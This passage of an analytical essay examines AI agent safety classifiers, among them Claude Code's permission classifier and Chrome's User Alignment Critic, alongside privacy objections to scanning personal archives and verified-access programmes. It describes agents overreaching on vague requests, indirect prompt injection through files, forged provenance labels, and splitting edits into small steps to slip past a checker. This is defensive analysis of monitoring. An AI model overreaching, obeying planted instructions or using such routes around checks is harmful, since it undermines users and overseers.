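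This classifier doesn't check file reads, file searches or edits inside the project folder, all of which are always allowed. For other actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, a quick filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

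| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A false alarm causes little disruption here, because the agent receives the reason and tries another route. The system stops and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

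Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, including one in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve a plainly dangerous command during a coding session. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is large. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

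Another of these tests complicates the case for withholding material. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new context included explicit rules about handling data, as well as whether a code repository was public or private and whether it held unsaved work. The software can look up these facts about a repository itself, but the text of a file or web page is whatever its author chose to write. Both results make sense if a checker becomes more accurate when given reliable facts about an action's consequences and less accurate when given long passages of other people's prose.

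### The User Alignment Critic in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar design that Google uses for the agent in its Chrome browser. One model reads web pages and plans the next action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes the action based on whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

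Chrome also limits what the agent may read and do according to where content comes from. It sorts websites into those the agent can read and those where it can also click and type. If a page contains an embedded frame from a site on neither list, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model. The component that draws up the lists doesn't read web content either. Google's simpler first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the lists, so readers can't tell how often they stop legitimate tasks or let bad ones through.

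Both companies still scan what their agents read, but they look for attempts to control the agent rather than for dangerous subjects. In Claude Code, a separate probe checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. Chrome checks every page for such instructions and can stop an action that they have prompted.

Neither system checks for dangerous knowledge. The permission classifier is meant to stop deletions, leaks and similar damage, and Chrome's critic checks whether an action matches the user's goal. If a user asked Claude Code to write a protocol for growing a pathogen and save it in the project folder, the permission classifier would never examine the file. Anthropic relies on other safeguards to catch such content. The classifiers on its Fable models, which read files and search results, also operate in Claude Code. The historian's agent could therefore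 open all 20 notes without a permission check and then lose access to Fable because of the notes' contents.

The success of action checks doesn't automatically extend to weapons knowledge. Sending passwords to a stranger is suspicious whatever led to it, so a checker can flag it without reading the file that prompted it. But a line of technical advice may be harmless or decisive depending on the document it completes, so the checker may need to read that document too.

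### When the request is in the file

The view is weakest when a file contains the real request, such as when a user writes "carry out the plan in notes.txt". The agent's action may not reveal much either. Claude Code's permission classifier examines a script that the agent has written and now wants to run, because the agent wrote it through a tool call. A script that was already in the folder would presumably appear only as a filename.

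A partial remedy is to have the classifier treat text as a request whenever the model is allowed to obey it. The 2025 Model Spec lets users pass authority to a file explicitly or implicitly. A coding agent, for example, should normally follow a project's instruction file. Once the user tells the agent to carry out notes.txt, the classifier would apply the threshold for typed text to the instructions in that file. The historian's notes would remain data, because the request was to plan around them, not to do what they describe.

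Implicit permission has no clear boundary. OpenAI tells its model to use context and common sense, for example by trusting an instruction file in the working folder more than an unknown text file among the downloads. A classifier that makes the same judgement will sometimes be wrong, and a model may follow an instruction that the classifier treated as data. Checking the model's reply as well would catch some of these cases.

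### Small additions to a user's draft

A model can also do serious harm while appearing only to edit. Suppose a user uploads a flawed protocol and asks for better grammar, and the model corrects 40 commas and one temperature. The temperature is a small change to the text, but it could be the only correction that affects whether the protocol works.

OpenAI's ban on correcting or completing harmful instructions is aimed at this case, but it depends on the model detecting that it is doing so. A classifier that compares the reply with the draft could catch changes the model misses, and could check especially for altered quantities, materials and order of steps. It would need enough scientific knowledge to tell a dangerous correction from a fixed typing error, which probably means a larger and more expensive classifier.

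The classifier must also compare each new version with the user's original draft throughout a conversation. If it compares each version only with the one before, a user can ask for 30 small improvements, none of which looks important, and the classifier can miss how much the draft has changed in total. The software therefore has to keep the original and record which later passages the model wrote. This method doesn't work if the user opens a new session and uploads the improved draft as their own work.

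### Wrong and forged labels

All these remedies rely on labels that record where text came from, and those labels can be wrong even when no one is trying to deceive the system. When a user pastes a web page into a message, the software labels it as typed text. A stranger's email stored in a private archive is labelled "private file". When a model summarises a long session, the summary mixes the user's words with lines from websites and tools.

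In Claude Code, when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic's permission classifier therefore checks the task at delegation, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case that agent has followed instructions in something it read.

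A more general remedy is to keep labels attached to text when an agent copies or summarizes it. If the agent copies a paragraph from a website into the historian's notes, the paragraph keeps the label "website". A summary takes the label of its least trusted source. This is safe, but after a long session with a few searches, almost everything the agent has written will carry the lowest label, and the labels will no longer distinguish much.

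Attackers can forge labels too. If the software marks the end of a quotation with a particular string, a web page can include that string and continue as if the user were speaking. Structured formats reduce this risk if the software consistently alters any such string inside the quoted text. Chrome has a stronger defence, because the browser determines which site a page came from and the page's author can't change that. But a correct address doesn't identify who wrote the words. Parker lists user reviews among the places where planted instructions appear, and those reviews can be on a respectable shopping site.

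If private files face a higher threshold than typed text, a dishonest user can get lenient treatment without forging anything, by putting the request in a private file that is accurately labelled. The best protection is to hold the reply to a strict threshold whatever the labels are. The historian could still get a timetable, but the classifier might block a faithful summary of the historian's own notes on the plant unless it compares the summary with the notes and relies on the label that identifies them as the historian's.

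## The case for keeping personal archives out of the provider's checks

Comparing a reply with the historian's notes might reduce false alarms, but the provider's classifier would still read every note the agent retrieved. Privacy advocates object to the reading itself, however accurate the classifier is.

### What an archive holds

Most of what is in a personal archive was meant only for its owner to read, whereas people write prompts for the assistant. The historian's archive may hold a medical scan result, a draft will and papers from a dispute with a landlord alongside the notes on weapons plants. Retrieval doesn't separate work from private matters, so a request for "everything due next week" could bring up a hospital appointment along with a chapter deadline.

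Archives also contain other people's information. In WIRED's *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that if a friend's agent can open the friend's contacts, mail and calendar, "they're accessing my data too, and I don't want them to". The retired officials in the historian's archive agreed to talk to a historian, but nobody asked them whether an AI company's classifier could read what they said, and the historian can't consent for them.

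Users often don't know which passages the software has sent. Participants at a privacy event that OpenAI held in Dublin in December 2025 complained that agents ask for broad permissions such as "access your files", when a user might want to allow access for one purpose and a limited time. Agents can also leak information by including more in their output than the task requires, according to *Capable but Careless*, a 2026 test of agents that operate ordinary computer applications.

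Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to the access that agents need. She argues that agents with this access are incompatible with end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. An agent that reads the message on the device, before encryption or after decryption, defeats that protection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists the concentration of personal information in assistants among the new risks of agents.

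### Contextual integrity

The most influential theory behind these objections is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain why people can object to surveillance even in public places. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but telling an employer the same information would break the norms of medicine.

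Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a court's warrant. Changing any one of the five parameters can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The table shows them for one of the historian's interview notes.

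| Parameter | Historian writes the note | Assistant uses the note | Classifier scores the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Historian | Agent software | Agent software |
| Recipient | Historian, at a later date | Provider's model | Provider's classifier |
| Subject | Retired official | Retired official | Retired official and historian |
| Type | Research notes | Research notes | Possible sign of a weapons risk |
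| Transmission principle | For private use | To carry out a request | As a condition of the service |

In the last column, the historian becomes a subject of the information. The note was about a retired official and a production plant, but the provider uses the score to help decide how to treat the person who wrote it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI memory, calls this kind of movement contextual migration, in which a system transfers information it legitimately holds in one setting to another with different norms.

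A defender of the checks could answer that the recipient hasn't changed, because the same company runs the model and the classifier. Nissenbaum's five parameters don't handle this objection well. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, the recipient's use of the information, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. The sixth parameter would help here, because answering a question and policing the person who asked it are different uses of the same note.

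Nissenbaum starts by favouring existing norms, but a flow of information that breaks them can still be acceptable. She judges it by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. In medicine, this may justify passing a patient's details to public health officials against the patient's wishes, to stop a disease from spreading. Someone who wanted classifiers to look for biological weapons could make a similar argument, but would have to show that reading private notes helps to prevent an attack, as reporting an infection helps to contain an outbreak.

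It is also unclear which norms apply to an agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity, because one instruction can send an agent through many services and there are no settled expectations yet for what it does there. People have long had expectations about letters and diaries, but not about a diary that software searches for its owner. Contextual integrity can be used to describe precisely what a check changes, but there is not yet agreement on how to use it to judge whether the change is acceptable.

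### Effects on research

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear how an observer will react. In Nissenbaum's medical example, patients who expect their information to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stop seeking treatment, which endangers their own health and other people's. The historian might leave the most sensitive interviews out of the archive, write notes in vague language or pick a safer subject for the next chapter. A provider's count of blocked requests would not include these changes.

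The best-known evidence that monitoring discourages reading comes from government surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. This supports the general idea, but readers who fear the police have more at stake than a historian who fears being moved to a weaker model.

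Evidence about AI assistants is more indirect. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate invented cases of data sharing as appropriate or concerning. The terms on which data was shared affected their ratings most. This suggests that clear limits on what a check may do with a note could reassure some users, though the survey measured opinions about sharing, not whether people changed what they wrote.

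Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about the software their schools required. According to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), most students were comfortable with the routine collection of academic data, but about half were uneasy about tools that tracked their devices or behaviour. Chanenson and Chetty warn that students who seem to accept the software may only be complying. Researchers could likewise keep using an assistant because their work depends on it, so continued use is poor evidence that a check has no chilling effect.

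### The father whose photographs Google flagged

The clearest precedent for automated checks on personal files is a case Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a San Francisco father, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful, and he took photographs on his Android phone to track the problem. According to ACS's *Google bans father for taking naked pics of son*, a telehealth service then advised him to send the pictures to a doctor, who diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

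Android phones copy photographs to Google Photos by default, and Google scans them when they arrive. Its software flagged Mark's pictures as possible child sexual abuse material, and an employee who reviewed them didn't correct the mistake. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes Hill's later report that human moderators judged that the images violated Google's rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that employees then examined all of Mark's photos of family and friends.

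A couple of days after taking the pictures, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account. He lost his email, his phone number, his stored photographs and files, and his way of logging in to other services. He appealed and explained the medical reason for the pictures, but the appeal failed. Google had also reported him to the authorities, and some months later he received an envelope from the San Francisco police, who had investigated him and gone through the data that Google supplied. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred".

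Mark sent Google the police finding, but the company wouldn't restore his account. It told the *Times* that it had found a second item, a video of a child lying in bed with a naked woman. Mark didn't remember the video and couldn't watch it because his account was closed. He thought it probably showed a private moment between his wife and son. Google flagged a father in Houston within a day of Mark, over photographs taken for similar reasons. The police cleared him too, and he also lost his account. Hill later told Pixel Envy that neither man had recovered his account, though one got back some of the data that Google had given to the police.

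Nobody outside Google knows how common such mistakes are. According to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), Google filed more than 600,000 reports of abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021. Most of these actions may well have been justified, but a mother in Colorado also lost her account after her nine-year-old uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes Hill's description of how the mother got her account back after four months, once the *Times* had raised the case.

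Google now says people review all newly identified material before the company acts on it. A user whose account has been disabled can appeal twice and supply more information the second time. Google may still examine other content in the account after a flag. These rules give a parent a better chance to explain, but human reviewers had also looked at Mark's photographs.

The images alone didn't show the conversation with the doctor that made them innocent. The historian's note on a production plant could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it arrived without the book it was for. The consequences are usually much milder, since a fallback gives the historian a weaker model but doesn't close an email account. Possessing child sexual abuse material is also a crime, while possessing notes on the history of weapons generally isn't. The case is therefore a stronger warning about what companies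 do after a flag than about scanning alone.

### What data protection law requires

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) explains how British data protection law applies to AI agents. Several of its principles are directly relevant to safety classifiers, though applying them takes some inference.

One argument for keeping personal archives out of the provider's checks is that the checks may not need them. Under Article 5 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may process only the personal information it needs for a specified purpose. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, adds that an agent shouldn't have access to information just because it might be useful later. A provider that runs a classifier on private notes should therefore be able to explain why a narrower check wouldn't do. It would struggle to do that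 if the aim were to stop an agent from deleting files or leaking passwords, because Claude Code's permission classifier does this without reading the files. Weapons knowledge is a harder case, because a short reply can complete a method described in a file.

A provider can make almost any check look necessary by defining its purpose broadly, a problem the privacy researcher Noah Apthorpe raised at the June 2026 symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe. Every note is potentially relevant to "preventing misuse", but far fewer are relevant to "stopping the model from supplying missing steps in a weapons protocol". Apthorpe recommends testing a practice against people's expectations as well as its stated purpose, because a company can manipulate either one.

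Stricter rules cover "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. An organisation needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the conditions in Article 9 to process it. The ICO applies this to sensitive facts that an agent infers as well as those it reads. Explicit consent is one of the Article 9 conditions, but a user who must accept the check to use the assistant may not have the genuine choice that consent requires.

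Doctors and lawyers also have a duty of professional secrecy. Article 9 allows doctors and others bound by secrecy to process health data to provide care, but scanning a patient's letter for weapons knowledge isn't part of that care. Lawyers still owe their clients confidentiality after agreeing to an AI company's terms. The profession's rules and the contract with the provider determine whether sending a client's file to an assistant breaches that duty, so a lawyer needs to settle the question before connecting the archive.

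The people mentioned in an archive have rights too, and an organisation that obtains their personal information from someone else must normally tell them within a reasonable period. The ICO calls a failure to do so "invisible processing", because people can't exercise rights over processing they don't know about. A provider could hardly write to every correspondent whose letter passes through a classifier, and the law makes exceptions where notice would take disproportionate effort. Correspondents who aren't told depend entirely on the provider to limit what it does with their information.

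The law also requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Switching models for one request probably isn't a significant decision, but closing an account might be.

Regulators have begun to separate what an agent may read from what a company may do with it afterwards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, issued a statement on AI agents on 4 December 2026. AI Policy Log's *Irish DPC* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents could reach, and that the commission secured their commitments not to. Although the statement concerned training rather than safety checks, it supports the view that permission to use a message for one task doesn't extend to every other use.

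### Whether a machine's reading matters

Defenders of whole-context scoring reply that the model has to process a letter to summarise it, so the text is already on the provider's servers by the time a classifier scores it. A probe like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++ doesn't require a separate pass over the text. Google Photos, by contrast, could have stored Mark's pictures without analysing what they showed. On this view, a machine check adds little to the loss of privacy unless the provider stores something, reports it or acts on it.

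Nissenbaum's theory partly supports this reply, because it has no presumption against the flow of information and doesn't treat all data collection as a violation. A full exemption for archives would also be hard to implement. A faithful summary of a private note repeats what the note says, so checking the summary would also mean examining the archive's contents. Exempting such summaries as well would widen the loophole for users who hide a harmful request in a private file.

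The counterargument is that a verdict about a person is new information. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain" in which analysts derive higher-order facts from simpler ones. The American retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers who accepted that Target knew what they had bought were still shocked that it knew they were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the rules for shopping records shouldn't automatically apply to what is inferred from them. If anything, the stricter rules for information about pregnancy may justify tighter limits on the purchase records that reveal it.

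A classifier's score can work in the same way. The historian gave the assistant notes about a plant, and the provider now holds a judgement that the historian's activity may involve biological weapons. The historian never wrote this down and may not be able to correct it. Nissenbaum also discusses labels that companies invent, such as "rural everlasting", a marketing category for older, poorer people in the countryside. Such a label matters for privacy because it singles people out for different treatment, as "flagged for biology" also does.

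Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about information that an AI system had generated about them. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary, participants found it less appropriate to share outputs about the distant future than outputs closer to the present. A suspicion that someone might one day build a weapon is a prediction about the distant future, although the survey didn't ask about safety checks.

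The reply is less convincing when a score decides one request and is then discarded. The historian may still get a weaker model, but no lasting judgement remains. The privacy argument becomes much stronger once the provider attaches the score to an account, combines it with earlier scores or shows the passage to an employee. The argument therefore supports strict limits on what the provider does with scores more clearly than it supports a complete exemption for archives.

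### Filtering on the user's device

Filtering the archive before anything reaches the provider could reduce the conflict. Participants at OpenAI's event in Dublin proposed MindGuard, a program that would run on the user's phone or computer and intercept an agent's requests for data. The user would specify which agent may use which data, for what purpose and for how long. MindGuard would block any other request or return invented, neutral data, unless the user agreed to the request. The team demonstrated a prototype, but OpenAI didn't endorse the proposal.

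Such a filter could keep the historian's medical letters and family correspondence out of a search for chapter deadlines, so they would reach neither the model nor the provider's checks. But it can't protect a note that the model needs. The provider's classifier can score the interview about the production plant if the filter lets it through, and blocking it means the agent plans next week's writing without it. Replacing it would be worse, because the historian might not notice that the plan relied on invented data.

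Filters also struggle to recognise the setting a passage came from. *PerceptFence* (2026) presents a filter for assistants that can view a user's screen or hear speech. The filter blocks sensitive material by category unless the user's settings for that session allow it. This is simpler than contextual integrity because it ignores who sent the information, whom it concerns and on what terms it was shared. If the historian blocked health information, the filter might remove a declassified report on a plague outbreak, but allowing it could also let through a sister's letter about her cancer.

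A provider could run its safety classifier on the user's device and receive only the result. This would keep the text private only if the main model also ran on the device, since a model on the provider's servers would still have to receive the passage. A classifier small enough for a phone might also make more mistakes, and an attacker who controlled the phone could test unlimited ways of disguising harmful text or replace the classifier with a program that approved everything.

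Running a check locally does not make it private if the device reports what it finds. In 2021 Apple proposed software that would search photographs on its users' own devices and report matches to the authorities. Critics objected that the software could report a phone's owner, even though the search would run on the phone itself. According to the EFF, Apple dropped the plan after a public outcry.

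## The case for deciding by who the user is

A classifier's only input is text, whether it runs on a phone or on the provider's servers. Supporters of verified access argue that text is sometimes not enough to tell an honest specialist from a would-be attacker, because both can have the same papers and type the same request. They want the provider to find out who the user is and what the work is for, and to set the safeguards accordingly.

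### When honest and harmful work look alike

According to Anthropic, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A poisoner might want the same components and search for the same papers. Makers of live vaccines have the same problem, since their searches can also resemble those of someone planning harm.

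If the pharmacologist and the poisoner write the same text, a classifier gives both the same score, so no threshold can let one through and stop the other. By Bayes' rule, text that harmful and harmless users write equally often leaves the prior odds of a harmful aim unchanged. Capable attackers try to make their text uninformative in this way by imitating ordinary research. Verification is meant to lower the prior odds for the people it admits.

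Anthropic bases its worry about such attackers partly on the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But a state can also supply a real institute, trained scientists and genuine passports, so identity checks may work worst against the attackers with the most resources.

The overlap between honest and harmful text is also smaller than these examples suggest. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks in August 2026 by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, with no new information about who was asking, so much of the text that the old classifier blocked could be sorted by content.

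The case for verifying users is strongest when an honest user needs a dangerous answer. A vaccine researcher may need detailed help growing a pathogen, but a provider that judges only the request and the reply would have to refuse, because an attacker's would look the same. The case is weaker for the historian, who wants only a timetable.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has built this idea into its products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has broad safeguards, but only users whom Anthropic has vetted through its cybersecurity or life sciences programme can use Mythos.

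For most scientific work, the difference seems small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But we can't infer much about virology from an average over many sciences, and a virologist could find most of a day's work blocked.

In cybersecurity, verification matters to far more people. Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), because the skills that find and fix a weakness also help someone exploit it. The expanded programme, which opened on 6 October 2026, has three tiers covering Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out their terms.

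| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

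An individual applying for the Defense tier needs a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) says researchers also need a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's help page doesn't list one among the things to prepare.

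The Red Team tier requires much more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. For the Specialized tier, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents it from doing. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

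Some things stay off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also ruled out ransomware development, whatever the user's status, in a September 2026 support email that Fintable (2026) published.

Anthropic has said less about the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life science professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The programme partly delivers the trusted access that Anthropic promised biologists in August. A blocked user may not hear of it, however, because on the help page about Fable's blocks Anthropic directs security workers to their own programme but still says it plans to consider wider access for biology research.

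When Anthropic invited applications for rare disease research grants in summer 2026, it wrote that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Exempting projects puts more weight on purpose than on identity. This suits research well, because one scientist may have a harmless project and a risky one in the same year.

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A user who enrolled in it and then applied for Anthropic's cyber programme wrote on bubbles.town that the two are similar.

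### What verification does to retrieved files

Anthropic defines its cyber tiers by activity, with malware analysis in one and exploit writing in another. The programme's rules don't mention files, search results or memory, and nothing in them suggests that a classifier reads less of a verified user's context or treats a retrieved note more leniently than a typed question.

Verified users may still benefit when their agents open files. If Anthropic relaxes its cyber classifier for an incident responder, a retrieved malware report should trigger it less often because the subject is now allowed. But the relaxation would apply to everything in the context, including the user's requests and the model's replies. To relax the classifier only for what a trusted user reads, a provider would also need provenance labels and separate thresholds.

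Anthropic warns approved members that they may still meet refusals and blocks on allowed work. The email that Fintable published tells blocked users to check that they are using the approved account and that the activity is within scope, then report the block through a special form. These reports may improve the classifier, but they won't help an agent that a block has already stopped partway through a task.

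### People without an institution

Deciding by identity favours people whose work is easy to document. Anthropic advises applicants to link to public registries, certification directories and similar sources, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A penetration testing firm can easily meet that standard, but a retired engineer who investigates malware as a hobby may find it harder.

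Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who report software flaws for rewards) can all apply for the cyber programme's Defense tier with an ordinary paid plan. The delay is tolerable if Anthropic keeps to its two-day target. But individuals can't apply for the Red Team tier, however skilled they are, and the programme isn't available on the free plan.

A student may depend on their university to apply as an organisation. An owner or administrator of the university's account has to submit the application, and on some plans an administrator then decides who gets access. The list of intended users doesn't include journalists. A reporter who analyses spyware could apply as an individual researcher, but one who only reads leaked reports about spyware would have trouble describing that as security work.

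It is less clear who can get access for biology. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations", while the account on bubbles.town says both programmes are also open to vetted individuals. Either way, the life sciences programme is for people who do biology. Historians, arms-control analysts and reporters read about dangerous biology but don't practise it, and they are the people most likely to have alarming archives for harmless reasons.

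### Identity as a privacy cost

Verification gives the provider more information about the user. Before the historian applied, the provider had an account, a payment card and some worrying notes. Afterwards it would also hold, or have obtained through its identity check, proof of the historian's legal identity and a description of the research. A false alarm about biological weapons would then be linked to a named person whose passport the provider had checked.

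Applicants to the cyber programme also accept more monitoring. Anthropic by default requires members to let it retain their data, and requires that its staff can review automated safety flags. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. A company testing its own servers may find that trade fair, but it is worse for a journalist with confidential sources, who would give up privacy to have an assistant read private documents.

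Organisations can spare most of their staff the identity check. On Anthropic's Team plan, every user gets access once the organisation is approved, so one person's documents can be enough to give many colleagues access. This protects the colleagues' privacy, but the provider then relies on the employer's judgement about people the provider has never checked.

### Stolen accounts and planted instructions

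A verified account is worth stealing because the thief gets the looser safeguards without facing the checks. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's entry rules require organisations in the Defense tier to use multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in, and to replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, these organisations will have to use a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

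The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These measures should make theft harder and shorten the time a stolen key is useful. They protect much less against a dishonest employee, who has a valid login, an approved device and a clean record.

An attacker may be able to exploit a verified account without logging in to it. Suppose a verified tester's agent opens a file in which a stranger has planted an instruction (an indirect prompt injection). The tester's login is genuine, but the agent is about to follow the stranger's instruction, with fewer restrictions than an ordinary agent has. Verifying a user doesn't establish who wrote the user's files, so providers would still need to scan retrieved text for planted instructions, perhaps more strictly for verified accounts than for others.

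### Archives that cross fields

People's archives rarely cover only one speciality. For example, a security analyst in the Defense tier might investigate a break-in at a vaccine laboratory, with an evidence folder that contains both malware samples and copies of the stolen laboratory protocols. The tier covers only the malware, because Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, and its biology safeguards apply in full at every tier. The analyst's agent could therefore analyse the malware, but the biology safeguards could block it when it lists what the thieves took.

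The analyst could also apply to the life sciences programme, but a single client would hardly qualify them as a life scientist. A temporary exemption for the investigation, like those Anthropic offered to consider for rare disease projects, would fit better.

Approval also applies to an account, not to the person who owns the archive. Anthropic doesn't carry approval from one organisation to another, and it counts a customer's Claude account and developer account as separate organisations. A researcher who opens the same folder at the office and at home could be treated as a verified user in one place and an unverified user in the other.

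### A permission that would suit the historian

Neither of Anthropic's programmes fits the historian. The cyber programme would leave the biology classifier unchanged, and the life sciences programme is for a different profession. If it admitted the historian anyway, it would grant too much, since more permissive biology safeguards might also allow technical questions that a history book doesn't require.

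A more suitable permission would cover reading only. The provider could check the historian's publications or book contract, then raise the threshold for flagging the historian's own notes on weapons programmes while holding replies to the ordinary standard. An impostor would gain little from this permission, so the provider could accept modest evidence.

That low risk also weakens the case for asking who the historian is. If the provider still checks the reply strictly, it could give every user the same leniency about their own notes without collecting identity documents. Knowing who the user is would help mainly in borderline cases, such as a long summary that brings together the scattered details of a production method.

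### Scaling access and measuring the checks

Anthropic's response to people who lack access is that it is widening access in stages. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* states the goal as reaching "as many defenders as we safely can". An early scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. The October programme then opened Mythos to individuals.

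Another way to reach more people, without a passport check for each customer, is to let verified firms work for unverified customers. A security company can use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff review the results before the client receives them. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. This approach wouldn't suit someone who wants to ask questions about a personal archive, because they need to prompt the model, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that allow that.

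The benefits of access look large. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them have so far been rated critical or high severity. Those numbers are a good argument for giving defenders strong models, but they don't measure how well Anthropic chooses the defenders.

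To measure that, a provider would have to publish what share of honest applicants it turns away and what share of dangerous ones it admits. Anthropic's description of the cyber programme doesn't include either rate, the number of members, or how often the classifiers still block approved work. The share of dangerous applicants admitted is hard to know because successful impostors go undetected, but a provider could estimate it by paying testers to apply with false credentials.

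The rates at which a check admits honest and dangerous applicants matter because attackers have a strong reason to seek looser safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check admits 80% of honest applicants and 1% of dangerous ones. The odds that a person is dangerous are then 80 times lower among those admitted than among all applicants. But if attackers are 80 times as likely as other users to apply, the people admitted will be no safer on average than the general public, and they will be using a model with fewer restrictions.

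## Does more context make the verdict more accurate?

A provider might not need the historian's passport if the historian's notes already showed what the work was for. Supporters of whole-context scoring expect such notes to help a classifier, while people who would treat notes as data expect them mostly to confuse it. Experiments can settle this disagreement, but most published tests use harmless documents, very long texts or the ordinary output of an agent's tools, which differ from the historian's case in important ways.

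### Harmless documents and changed verdicts

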